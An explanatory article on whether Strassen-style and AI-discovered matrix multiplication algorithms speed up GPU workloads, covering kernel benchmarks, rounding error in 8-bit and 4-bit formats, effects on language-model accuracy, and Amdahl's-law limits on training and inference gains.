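In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a 48-product identity for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. It would not have helped with real matrices, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, for a total of at least 144, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) describes a version that mathematicians soon found without complex numbers. The same paper converts another AlphaEvolve identity,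 which multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix with 63 products, by multiplying certain rows and columns by the imaginary unit. The result is an equivalent identity with only rational coefficients, such as ½.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* gives a version with 48 products and 204 other operations, but it claims no measured speedup and leaves numerical experiments to future work. On a GPU, the natural comparison is with two levels of Winograd's variant, which use 49 products and 165 additions. Using one fewer product saves n³/32 operations. If all additions ran separately, the 39 extra ones would move about 14.6n² bytes, so the 48-product version would be faster than Winograd's only above about n = 138,000 on an H100. Fusion would lower that threshold, but the 48-product version uses only 2% fewer multiplications.

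Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose gives a symmetric result, so a program can compute half of it and copy the rest. *On fast multiplication of a matrix by its transpose* (2020) looks for versions of Strassen's identity that need fewer operations because both factors come from the same matrix. In 2025 Dmitry Rybin and colleagues found an identity for 4-by-4 blocks that uses 26 general products and 8 products of a block with its own transpose. Applied recursively, it takes about 5% fewer operations than the previous best method. Applied once on top of GEMM, it saves 6.25% of the operations compared with a standard routine that already exploits the symmetry. The identity doesn't help with the products of weights and inputs that make up most of the computation in a language model, because those don't multiply a matrix by its own transpose.

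### Kernels that researchers have timed

In a 2020 journal paper, Huang and colleagues reported that their one-level kernel became faster than cuBLAS on the V100 at n = 1,536 and was up to 11% faster for larger matrices. A two-level version, with separate additions at the top level and fused ones below, became faster at 7,680 and was 19% faster at 20,480. The fully fused kernel could also multiply larger matrices in the GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory, with n up to 36,000, compared with 22,500 for the older program.

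These tests used 32-bit numbers on the V100's ordinary circuits, which peak at 15.7 trillion operations a second. The chip's tensor cores can do eight times as many with 16-bit inputs.

Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor to find fast algorithms for particular chips by rewarding short running times. They split 8,192-by-8,192 matrices into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. AlphaTensor searched for ways to combine the blocks, and the standard routine multiplied the 2,048-by-2,048 blocks themselves. The resulting V100 algorithm uses as many multiplications as two levels of Strassen and more additions, but it runs faster because the compiler can fuse those additions more easily. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives median gains of 8.5% on the V100 and 10.3% on Google's AI chip, the TPU. Google DeepMind puts the gain for large matrices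 at 10% to 20%. Algorithms tuned for one chip did worse on the other.

*Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (Jangda, 2026) presents SubCuber, a compiler that generates these kernels. Jangda says earlier kernels either access memory too often or fail to overlap memory access with computation. SubCuber's kernels are up to 12% faster than CUTLASS and cuBLAS with one level of recursion and up to 22% faster with two, compared with 8% and 16% for earlier approaches. For matrix products from language models such as LLaMA-3 405B, the gain is up to 16%. These are maximum gains, and typical ones may be smaller.

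Zhu and colleagues ran the most extensive test. They combined each of 24 weight shapes, taken from two language models and a video model, with 40 input sizes from 512 to 20,480 rows. For each of the 960 products, their program predicts whether standard GEMM or one of many Strassen-style algorithms will be fastest. On the H20, it was on average 7.5% faster than cuBLAS in 16-bit arithmetic and 7.6% faster than CUTLASS in 8-bit. For the products where it chose a Strassen-style algorithm, the gains were about 11%.

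*Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests seven-product kernels with 8-bit floating-point numbers on three GPUs. On the H20, these kernels were at least as fast as the standard one. They were 11.3% to 21.2% slower on the H100 and 9.9% to 15.4% slower on the H200, because preparing the factors and assembling the output took too long. The break-even formula predicts a smaller loss on the H200, which has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but more bandwidth.

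*Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, used 8-bit integers and found that running time depended heavily on how the kernels were written. With one level of recursion, the first kernels, written in Triton, took two to three times as long as the standard integer method. With two levels, they took 28 times as long. Most of the extra time came from computing the sums inside the kernel and from block products that were too short. The improved kernels compute the sums in a separate pass and run the products back to back. On an H20 with 8,192 input rows, they took 89% to 92% of the standard time with one level and 81% to 86% with two. Kernels with no overhead would take 87.5% and 76.6%.

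| Test | GPU and number format | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, one level | V100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | up to 11% faster |
| Huang and colleagues, two levels | V100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | up to 19% faster |
| Fawzi and colleagues, 4 × 4 blocks | V100 | cuBLAS | 8.5% faster |
| Zhu and colleagues, choice of algorithms | H20, 16-bit | cuBLAS | 7.5% faster on average |
| Zhu and colleagues, choice of algorithms | A100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | 11.8% faster on average |
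| Xie and colleagues, one level | H20, 8-bit integers | standard integer method | 9% to 12% faster |
| Xie and colleagues, two levels | H20, 8-bit integers | standard integer method | 16% to 23% faster |
| Xie and colleagues, seven products | H200, 8-bit floating point | standard 8-bit method | 9.9% to 15.4% slower |
| Xie and colleagues, seven products | H100, 8-bit floating point | standard 8-bit method | 11.3% to 21.2% slower |

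The formula for 16-bit products reproduces this pattern fairly well. At n = 8,192 with fused output, it predicts a gain of 11% on the H20, or 12% with prepared weights. On the H100, it predicts that the method takes 11% longer, or 1% longer with prepared weights. A gain on an H20 is therefore weak evidence of a gain on an H100 or B200, whose tensor cores do seven to eight times as many operations per byte of bandwidth as the H20's.

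### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

Some of the reported gains from Strassen are probably due to a weak baseline. Zhu and colleagues report that one level of Strassen beat cuBLAS by 3% to 17% for square matrices on the H20. One level can provide a gain of at most 14.3%, so cuBLAS must have been running below its best speed at the size where the gain was 17%.

The measurements by Yadav and colleagues suggest how this could happen. On a B200, cuBLAS takes 5.8 milliseconds at n = 16,384 and 0.66 milliseconds at n = 8,192. Splitting the large product into eight ordinary block products would take about 5.3 milliseconds, 10% faster than a single cuBLAS call. One level of Strassen with separate additions would take 5.5 milliseconds, with 4.6 for its seven products and 0.9 for the additions. A test against the single call would show a 5% gain for Strassen, even though the eight ordinary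 block products would be faster.

Retuning the standard method can also gain as much speed as using Strassen's. The AI-written kernels in *CUDA-L2* do all 2n³ operations, yet across 1,000 matrix shapes on an A100 they were 22% faster than PyTorch's default and 11.4% faster than cuBLAS's automatically tuned kernels. A Strassen-style kernel that beats PyTorch by 15% on that chip would therefore be slower than the best standard kernel, if these results hold for its matrix shapes.

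A speed above the hardware's peak is much better evidence. Zhu and colleagues calculate speed by dividing the schoolbook method's operation count by the measured time, so an algorithm that skips multiplications can exceed the chip's peak on this measure. Many of their matrix products did. No standard kernel can do this, however well tuned, because it has to perform all of those operations.

### Why libraries don't use these methods by default

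NVIDIA's standard routine has to work predictably for every matrix shape on every supported chip. Strassen-style methods make that harder because they need extra memory or more complicated kernels, round differently, and are slower for most small or narrow products. Even on the H20, which suits them well, the program by Zhu and colleagues used them for only 58% of the linear layers in DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit numbers. Supporting them also takes a lot of work, because about 100 algorithms, 10 kinds of hardware, 5 number formats and 1,000 tuning settings give 5 million possible versions.

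Shorter number formats weaken the case further because they speed up the multiplications, but the additions may still need 16 bits. On Rubin, the 8-bit rate is 4.4 times the 16-bit rate. If the additions stay in 16 bits, the break-even size with prepared weights rises from 6,200 to about 27,000.

Strassen's method also has a problem specific to language models. Each row of the input matrix usually belongs to one token, and a server often puts tokens from several users' requests into the same matrix. Strassen's method adds rows from different blocks together. The unwanted parts cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding can leave a trace of one user's text in another user's result.

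Xie and colleagues measured this by putting two requests into one batch and changing only the text of one. With the kernels from *FalconGEMM*, the answer to the other request changed for 40% to 44% of 164 questions. With a standard 8-bit kernel, it never changed. The effect could also leak information between requests. In at least 99.4% of cases, the researchers could tell which of 32 candidate texts one request contained from the probabilities of the other request's five most likely next tokens. A company that serves many customers could hardly use such kernels by default.

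Integers can avoid this problem. If every entry is a whole number between −63 and 63, the sum of two entries still fits into 8 bits, and the cancellation is exact. The integer kernels by Xie and colleagues use this range for one level, and their results match the standard integer method bit for bit. Each entry loses about one bit of precision. Two levels require entries between −31 and 31.

### The case for using them on large products

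The argument for using a Strassen-style algorithm on large compute-bound products is that a good kernel saves time on hardware a company already owns. Ordinary tuning on a B200 will soon have little left to improve, but the limit that Liu and colleagues calculated for standard kernels does not apply to Strassen's method.

Most of the objections also have technical answers. A library can choose an algorithm for each shape, falling back on GEMM when there is nothing to gain, and can prepare fixed weights in advance. Integer arithmetic removes both the rounding error of the additions and the leak between users. Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016) compared more than 20 fast algorithms in *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* and concluded that libraries could include such methods. Chip designers could also build the additions into the circuits. *Strassen Multisystolic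 Array Hardware Architectures* describes circuits of this kind, which use the saved multiplications to make the hardware smaller rather than faster.

This is a good argument for an optional mode, and on chips like the H20 such a mode is already worth trying. On a B200 the argument is much weaker. With prepared weights, the formula predicts a gain of 6.5% for a 16-bit product with n = 16,384 and a slight loss at n = 8,192. The 6.5% gain is only a little more than the 4.9% that Liu and colleagues gained over the best cuBLAS kernels by improving the standard method. The two gains can also be combined, since a Strassen-style program can use the better kernels for its seven products.

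### A test procedure

An engineer can check a claimed speedup as follows:

1. Take the matrix shapes from the model that is supposed to run faster, including the number of input rows. Large square matrices favor the new method.
2. Use the GPU and number format that the model will actually use, and give both methods the same format.
3. Search for the fastest standard kernel at each shape. Also time eight ordinary block products, to separate the effect of Strassen's identity from the effect of splitting the matrix.
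4. Time the whole operation, including additions, padding, format conversions and any following step that the standard kernel would have fused. Leave out the preparation of weights only if they stay fixed.
5. Run each method for several seconds on realistic numbers, so that the GPU reaches its steady speed under the power limit.
6. Record the peak memory use, including workspace and prepared weights.
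7. Compare both results with a high-precision product of the same matrices. For a server with several users, also change one request and check that the others' results stay the same.

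## Checking the rounding error in low-precision arithmetic

One level of Strassen's method roughly doubles the typical rounding error of an 8-bit matrix product. Language models can use such products with little loss of quality if engineers choose the variant of the method and the scaling carefully, but careless choices can ruin the models' output. Pass's 9/4 algorithm cannot use low-precision numbers because its intermediate results would have more than 10^110 digits.

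### How exact cancellation fails

Strassen's identity works because each unwanted term appears twice with opposite signs. A program rounds the block sums before multiplying them, so the two copies no longer match, and their difference stays in the answer.

Ballard, Benson and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication*, give a small example, which is easy to follow with three significant digits. Both rows of X are (1, 0.0016), and Y has rows (0.0016, 0.0016) and (1, 1). The top right entry of the product is 1 × 0.0016 + 0.0016 × 1 = 0.0032, and the schoolbook method gets it exactly. Strassen's method computes the same entry as M₃ + M₅:

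M₃ = 1 × (0.0016 − 1) = −0.9984, which rounds to −0.998

M₅ = (1 + 0.0016) × 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1.00

The sum is 0.002, which is 38% too small. The final addition is exact. The program lost the digits earlier, when it combined a small number with a large one.

The large number may even come from an entry that the result doesn't depend on. Suppose every entry of X is 1 and both rows of Y are (0.0016, 1). The top left entry of the product depends only on the first column of Y and should again be 0.0032. Strassen's method adds the 1 from the second column to 0.0016, rounds the sum to 1.00, and later subtracts the 1, which leaves 0.

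### Two kinds of guarantee

The schoolbook method guarantees the accuracy of each entry separately. *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) states that the error in an entry is at most about n × ε times the value the entry would have if all the numbers in its row and column were positive. Here ε is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 0.005 with three digits. In the first example, the error is at most 2 × 0.005 × 0.0032, or about 0.00003.

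Strassen-style methods have a weaker guarantee, which limits the error relative to the largest entry of X times the largest entry of Y, wherever those entries are. In the example, both entries are 1, so an error of 0.0012 counts as small even though it is 38% of the correct value.

Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues (2006), in *Fast matrix multiplication is stable*, cite a theorem by Miller that any method with the entry-by-entry error guarantee needs at least n³ operations. Every algorithm with an exponent below 3, including any found in the future, therefore lacks this guarantee.

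The weaker bound also grows with each level of recursion. Richard Brent made the first error analysis of Strassen's method and found a growth factor of 12, according to *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). Nicholas Higham later tightened the bound and accounted for the block size at which a program switches to the schoolbook method. Ballard and colleagues extended the analysis to any base identity and any number of levels. For large matrices, their bound is about 3 times the schoolbook bound after one level of Strassen and 9 times after two. The factor is 3 instead of 12 because each level also halves the length of the sums inside the blocks, which divides the bound by 4.

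Identities that save more multiplications usually lose more accuracy. An identity for 3-by-3 blocks with 23 products saves 15% of the multiplications and multiplies the error bound by 3.2, about the same factor as Strassen's. One of Smirnov's identities, with 40 products instead of 54, saves 26% but multiplies the bound by 48. These figures are for the worst case, and in tests on random matrices, Ballard and colleagues found that the error rose with every level but stayed below the bound.

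Demmel and colleagues proved that all recursive algorithms of this type are stable in the weaker sense, and that stable algorithms exist with exponents as close to ω as desired. Since ω is at most 9/4, stable algorithms exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. But "stable" only means that the error bound grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and offsetting that growth requires longer numbers. For Strassen's method carried down to single numbers, the power is about 3.58. At n = 16,384, guaranteeing a given accuracy would take about 50 extra bits, and a BF16 number has only 8 significant bits in total.

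The weaker guarantee matters less in scientific computing. With suitable scaling, the error bounds for Strassen's algorithm are comparable to those of the standard routines for solving systems of equations, so a program built on those routines can often use Strassen's algorithm without losing accuracy.

### Scaling and better variants

Scaling fixes both examples above. In the second example, the program divides each column of Y by its largest entry, which turns the first column into ones. Strassen's method then computes 2, and multiplying that by 0.0016 gives 0.0032. The program can scale the rows of X in the same way.

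This does not change the first example, where the largest entry in every row of X and every column of Y is already 1. There the program can multiply a column of X by a number and divide the matching row of Y by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged. Using 0.04 for the first column and 25 for the second makes every entry of both matrices 0.04. M₃ is then 0 and M₅ is 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032.

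Researchers have also looked for more accurate versions of the identity. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2024), in *Strassen's algorithm is not optimally accurate*, rewrote the seven products in a different basis and got smaller errors than earlier versions. They could show only that their version was within 2.6% of the best possible by their measure. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, Xie and colleagues proved that it is the best possible.

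That paper also gives a simple estimate of the typical error, which grows with the square root of a total over all the products. Each product contributes three sums of squared coefficients multiplied together: one for its left factor, one for its right factor and one for the output blocks that use it. Strassen's M₁ contributes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the other six products contribute 4 each, for a total of 32. The schoolbook method's eight products contribute 1 each, for a total of 8, so Strassen's typical error is √(32/8) = 2 times as large. The lowest total for seven products is 200/9, which gives a factor of 5/3.

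The factor applies again at each level, so two levels multiply the error by 4 with Strassen's original version and by 2.8 with the best one. The estimate assumes random entries and independent rounding errors, which is not quite true of real data. In tests on 2,352 products of real weights and activations from five language models, the best version still had a smaller error than Strassen's in 98.4% of them, and the typical reduction was 15%, close to the predicted 17%. Winograd's variant usually had a larger error than Strassen's.

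### Why 8-bit and 4-bit formats are harder

Doubling the rounding error is equivalent to losing one significant bit, and the usual 8-bit floating-point format has only 4.

Adding blocks also mixes numbers of different sizes. Between 1 and 2, this format can represent only multiples of 1/8, so 1 + 0.05 rounds back to 1. A standard 8-bit kernel avoids much of this problem by giving each token's row its own scale. Strassen's method adds the rows of different tokens, and the sum can have only one scale. If one row is much larger than the other, rounding removes most of the information in the smaller row.

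Integer kernels avoid rounding in the sums by limiting the codes to 63 for one level and 31 for two, so that no sum overflows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie and colleagues found that the limit of 31 gave a higher loss than a standard 8-bit floating-point kernel on three of four models. They also tried keeping the full range and correcting the overflows with extra products. Correcting only the entries that overflow brings the total to 86% to 89% of the schoolbook multiplications, while correcting every row and column that contains an overflow brings it to more than twice the schoolbook number. Tensor cores multiply whole tiles, so the correction that needs fewer multiplications is harder to run on them.

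Four-bit numbers are even less precise. The format can represent 4 and 1 but not their sum, 5, which lies halfway between 4 and 6. Groups of numbers share a scale, which causes another problem because Strassen's method also mixes blocks along the side that the two matrices share. For exact cancellation, all the mixed blocks must have the same scale along that side. NVFP4 has a new scale every 16 numbers, so the blocks could be at most 8 numbers long, while an ordinary kernel might process 64 at a time.

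The running totals inside a tensor core can lose digits too. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, modeled three older generations of NVIDIA tensor cores and found that their five-term adder would need three more bits for full accuracy. DeepSeek ran into a similar limit when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits. According to the model's 2024 technical report, the tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of each total, so DeepSeek's kernel moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. Strassen's method needs more precision in these totals because, with random entries, M₁ is typically twice as large as an ordinary block product, and much of it cancels later.

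### Running language models on Strassen-style products

The best argument for accepting these errors is that neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, trained language models with 8-bit arithmetic in every matrix product inside the transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up most of the model. The models did as well on later tasks as models trained in BF16. But the researchers had to change the architecture to reduce unusually large activations, which are also the most harmful to Strassen's method.

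Xie and colleagues tested the argument by replacing the matrix products in nearly all linear layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers on 240 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests.

| Matrix products | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16-bit | 34.6% | 84.2% |
| Standard, 8-bit | 33.8% | 83.3% |
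| Two levels of Strassen, 8-bit | 18.8% | 39.6% |
| One level, with repairs | 35.4% | 82.5% |
| Two levels of a more accurate variant, with repairs | 32.9% | 80.8% |
| *FalconGEMM*, separate output step | 31.7% | 80.0% |
| *FalconGEMM*, fused output step | 32.9% | 78.3% |

Two repairs recover most of the lost accuracy. The first scales each token's row before adding rows, and the second chooses how to round the weight sums so that the output has less error. One OpenBookQA question changes the score by 0.4 percentage points, so the small differences on that test mean little.

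A repaired version can score well and still have another fault. The rounding that lets one user's text affect another's result also lets later words in a text affect the scores of earlier ones, which should depend only on the text before them. When Xie and colleagues changed only the later text, the two repaired versions chose a different answer on 5.8% and 10% of the OpenBookQA questions, while the standard kernels never did.

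The same paper shows that the theoretical bounds predict little about a particular model. Flipping certain signs in two-level Strassen gives 512 versions that have the same product in exact arithmetic and the same values on the usual stability measures. In 8-bit arithmetic, the best version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 1.4 times the 16-bit value, and the worst raised it to 1,056 times that value. Strassen's original signs raised it to 63 times the 16-bit value, and changing a single sign could make a 761-fold difference.

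Xie and colleagues compared Strassen's original version with the most accurate one on larger models. On Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate version reduced the extra loss relative to the unquantized model from 0.108 to 0.049, which lowered the increase in perplexity from 11% to 5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced the extra loss only from 0.135 to 0.122.

One-level integer kernels did better. With codes up to 63 and standard techniques for reducing quantization error, their extra loss was no higher than that of the standard 8-bit floating-point kernel on any of the four models tested. All of these experiments used models that had already been trained. Training is a harder test because errors in one step change the weights used in the next.

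### What the 9/4 construction would add

The algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* needs exact arithmetic both for its block sums and for removing the small number ε. To remove ε, the program computes the product for many nonzero values of ε and combines the results so that every term containing ε cancels.

Another step magnifies errors far more. The algorithm fits a polynomial to w given values at the points 1 to w, then evaluates it at points up to 2w − 2. A polynomial can change rapidly outside the range of its data. With w = 10, its value at point 18 includes the sixth input multiplied by 2,042,040, and other terms of opposite sign have to cancel most of that. A 0.1% error in the sixth input becomes an error about 2,000 times as large as the input itself. In the smallest case that beats Strassen's exponent, w is about 1.5 × 10^110, and the largest multipliers have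 more than 10^110 digits.

Pass avoids rounding by working with integers. The identity computes a fixed whole-number multiple of the product, and the program divides by that number exactly at each level. The length of these integers doesn't matter for the proof, but a real program would have to store integers with more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe, even if every entry of the original matrices had one digit.

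A different choice of points could make the multipliers much smaller. Complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, for example, amplify rounding error far less in this kind of calculation. Demmel and colleagues' theorem shows that stable algorithms with exponents near 9/4 exist, but it does not show that any of them would be accurate with 8 or 16 bits.

### What to measure

An engineer who compares the new and standard kernels with a high-precision reference should use weights and activations recorded from single layers of the model. The test should report the error of each row as well as of the whole matrix, because a row of small values can be badly wrong without affecting the overall error much. Random matrices are a poor substitute for recorded data because, if their entries are independent and symmetric around zero, all 512 sign versions of two-level Strassen have the same distribution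 of overall error, although some of them ruin a real model.

The next step is to replace the products throughout the model and measure the loss on the same passages of text with both kernels. Loss is more sensitive than test scores. With 1,000 questions per test, Xie and colleagues could not distinguish Strassen's original version from the most accurate one, and they estimated they would need about 4,260 questions on one test and 98,000 on another. On Qwen2.5-72B, 32 passages were enough to show a clear difference in loss. For floating-point kernels, the engineer should also change the text after each scored word and check that the score stays the same, because information about the correct next word could leak into the prediction and make the loss misleadingly low.

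## Converting a faster multiplication into faster training and inference

If matrix products run 10% faster, training a large language model becomes roughly 5% to 7% faster, because GPUs also spend time on other operations and on exchanging data. When the trained model generates an answer, the gain is often close to zero, because the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory.

### The matrix products in one layer

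A language model is a stack of similar layers, each with two parts. Attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes every token separately. Most of the arithmetic in both parts consists of multiplying an input matrix, which has one row per token, by a weight matrix.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, is an example of the sizes involved. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, of which each token uses 104 billion. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its layers, 896 small feed-forward networks called experts replace the usual large one. A router picks 16 of them for each token, and two shared experts process every token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the other dimensions from the model's configuration file.

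The table covers one of the 69 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention that takes less computation on long texts. Where several matrices multiply the same input, the table shows them joined side by side as one wide matrix, which a GPU can multiply more efficiently. The last column shows the estimated change in each product's time from using one level of Strassen's method on a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic.

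| Weight matrix | Size | Weights used per token | Estimated time with Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query, key, value and gate | 7,168 × 49,152 | 352 million | 7% less |
| Attention: output | 12,288 × 7,168 | 88 million | 1% more |
| Compression before the experts | 7,168 × 3,584 | 26 million | 13% more |
| 16 routed experts, first step | 3,584 × 6,144 each | 352 million | 8% more |
| 16 routed experts, second step | 3,072 × 3,584 each | 176 million | 18% more |
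| Expansion after the experts | 3,584 × 7,168 | 26 million | 6% more |
| Shared experts, first step | 7,168 × 12,288 | 88 million | 2% less |
| Shared experts, second step | 6,144 × 7,168 | 44 million | 3% more |

Adding up the matrices of all layers and the output vocabulary gives 104 billion weights per token, which agrees with Moonshot's figure.

The estimates extend the earlier break-even formula to rectangular matrices. For a weight matrix with k rows and n columns, Strassen's method saves kn/4 operations per token and moves about 5.5k + 2n extra bytes, if the program prepares the weights in advance and fuses the output step. Compared with the standard method, the time is

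7/8 + (F/B) × (22/n + 8/k)/8,

where F/B is the chip's ratio of arithmetic rate to memory bandwidth, 281 for a B200. The smaller side of the matrix matters most, so the experts do badly even though they hold almost all of the model's weights. In the single layer without experts, the first feed-forward step has a joined matrix of 7,168 × 67,584, and the formula predicts a 7% saving there.

These estimates also assume that each product has enough rows to be compute-bound. The router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 56. In a batch of 16,384 tokens, the average expert gets 293 rows, and its first step has an arithmetic intensity of about 270 operations per byte. That is slightly below the B200's threshold of 281, so even the standard kernel would be limited by memory bandwidth. Giving each expert 8,192 rows would require a batch of about 459,000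 tokens.

Splitting the model across GPUs shrinks the matrices further. If eight GPUs share the large attention matrix, each holds a 7,168 × 6,144 piece, and the predicted 7% saving becomes a 4% loss.

Attention also includes products between tokens. In Kimi K3's 24 full-attention layers, the shared side of these products is fewer than 200 numbers long. Kernels such as FlashAttention compute them tile by tile without storing the full result, so there is no large matrix for Strassen's method to split.

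Training needs three products for each weight matrix, which give the layer's output, how to change the weights, and what to pass back to the previous layer. The weights change after every step, so a program has to prepare Strassen's factors again each time. If a GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step, this extra work reduces the saving on the large attention matrix from 7% to 2%.

### Where the time goes in training

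NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix products take about 70% of execution time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, matrix products take less than 50%. Sending tokens to the right experts and putting them back in order adds about 9% to a layer's time, even after optimization.

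*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of the much smaller Llama 3 8B on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Matrix products took about 60% of the time for the forward and backward passes. Attention took a larger share for longer texts, because its time grows with the square of the text length. Most of the remaining time went to simple operations, such as rescaling numbers, and to gaps between kernels.

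Communication between GPUs can take as long as the arithmetic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of the time in five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. For models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread across several machines, NVIDIA puts the share at up to 60% if engineers do not optimize communication. The shares for communication and arithmetic can add up to more than 100%, because GPUs can often do both at the same time.

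The speed of a whole training run also shows how much time goes to work other than matrix multiplication. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion operations a second per GPU for training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 system, while a single large 16-bit matrix multiplication on the closely related B200 runs at 1,500 to 1,700 trillion.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a program. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

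1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that matrix products take 60% of a training run and become 10% faster. The new time is 0.4 + 0.6/1.1 = 0.945 of the old one, so the run is 5.8% faster.

| Speed-up of the products | Products take 50% of the time | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 14.3% (limit for one level of Strassen) | 6.7% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
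| Products take no time at all | 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |

The limit in the last row also applies to training speedups from the 9/4 theorem. Under the naive reading of the exponent, products would be 1,448 times as fast at n = 16,384. If someone built a kernel that fast, a training run that spends 60% of its time on products would become 2.5 times as fast, and the rest of the work would then take nearly all of the time.

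The law assumes that the other work takes as long as before, so it overestimates the speed-up when arithmetic and communication overlap. Suppose a step runs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 9.5 milliseconds of communication at the same time, so it takes 10 milliseconds. If the arithmetic becomes 10% faster, it finishes after 9.1 milliseconds, but the GPUs still have to wait for the data until 9.5 milliseconds have passed. The step is only 5% faster, and speeding up the arithmetic further doesn't shorten it.

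*MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes ByteDance's training system, gives a similar condition for mixture-of-experts models. Communication stays hidden behind computation only while the experts' computation takes longer than moving their tokens between GPUs. Faster matrix multiplication shortens the computation, which makes this condition harder to meet. In tests on several kinds of GPU, the system reached a smaller share of peak speed on the faster ones because memory bandwidth had not kept up with the arithmetic rate.

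Training also increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from their scores. *RPEG* (2026), a method for planning such runs, assumes that reading weights and stored data takes up most of the time in the writing phase. If so, faster matrix multiplication would do little to speed up that phase.

### AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1%

The best-documented case of a faster kernel shortening a whole training run comes from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AI system of the same name made an important matrix multiplication kernel for the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

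Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that is 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time, a saving of 19%. If that saves 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. Gemini's training surely spends far more than 5% of its time on matrix products, so the improvement probably applied to only some of them. The 23% is also an average over many matrix sizes, and the sizes that take the most time may have gained more or less.

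AlphaEvolve made the Gemini kernel faster by finding better ways to divide the matrices into tiles. The kernel still does all the multiplications of the schoolbook method, so this gain did not come from a new multiplication algorithm such as AlphaEvolve's 48-product identity for 4-by-4 matrices, described in the same announcement.

The announcement includes two other results. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, and a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The scheduling rule involves no matrix multiplication, and it probably saves more computing than the 1% gain on one model's training.

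### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the input matrix has thousands of rows. The matrix products have nearly the same shapes as in the forward pass of training, and a faster kernel can help in the same way. In decode, the model generates one token at a time, so the input matrix has only one row per user at each step.

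Decode is slow because the GPU has to reread every weight it uses at each step. A 16,384-by-16,384 matrix in 8-bit form takes up 268 million bytes, and a B200 with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second needs about 34 microseconds to read it. Multiplying the matrix by one token's vector takes 537 million operations, which the chip can do in 0.12 microseconds at its peak of 4.5 petaflops. An algorithm that needed no arithmetic would therefore save less than 0.4% of the time.

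The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives a similar result. Its routed experts store each weight in 4 bits, plus one multiplier shared by each group of 32 weights. If the rest of the model uses 16 bits, each token for a single user requires reading about 137 billion bytes, which takes 17 milliseconds at the bandwidth of one B200. The arithmetic takes about 0.1 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit speed. Spreading the model across many GPUs shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio.

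Companies that run language models therefore process many users' tokens together, so that the GPU reads each weight once for all of them. For the 16,384-by-16,384 matrix, the arithmetic catches up with the reading at

4.5 × 10^15 / (2 × 8 × 10^12) = 281 tokens.

The 2 is there because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token. On a B200, 8-bit kernels sustain about 61% of peak speed, which lowers the number to about 170 tokens. The MI300X that Kurzynski and colleagues used has a 16-bit peak of 1.3 petaflops and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes a second, which gives 245 tokens. On Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, the 8-bit figure rises to about 456 because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth.

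*Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same distinction in a model that estimates how many GPUs a service needs. The model calculates the time of each product from the number of rows instead of assuming that all of decode is memory-bound. With few rows, most of the data that a product moves is weights.

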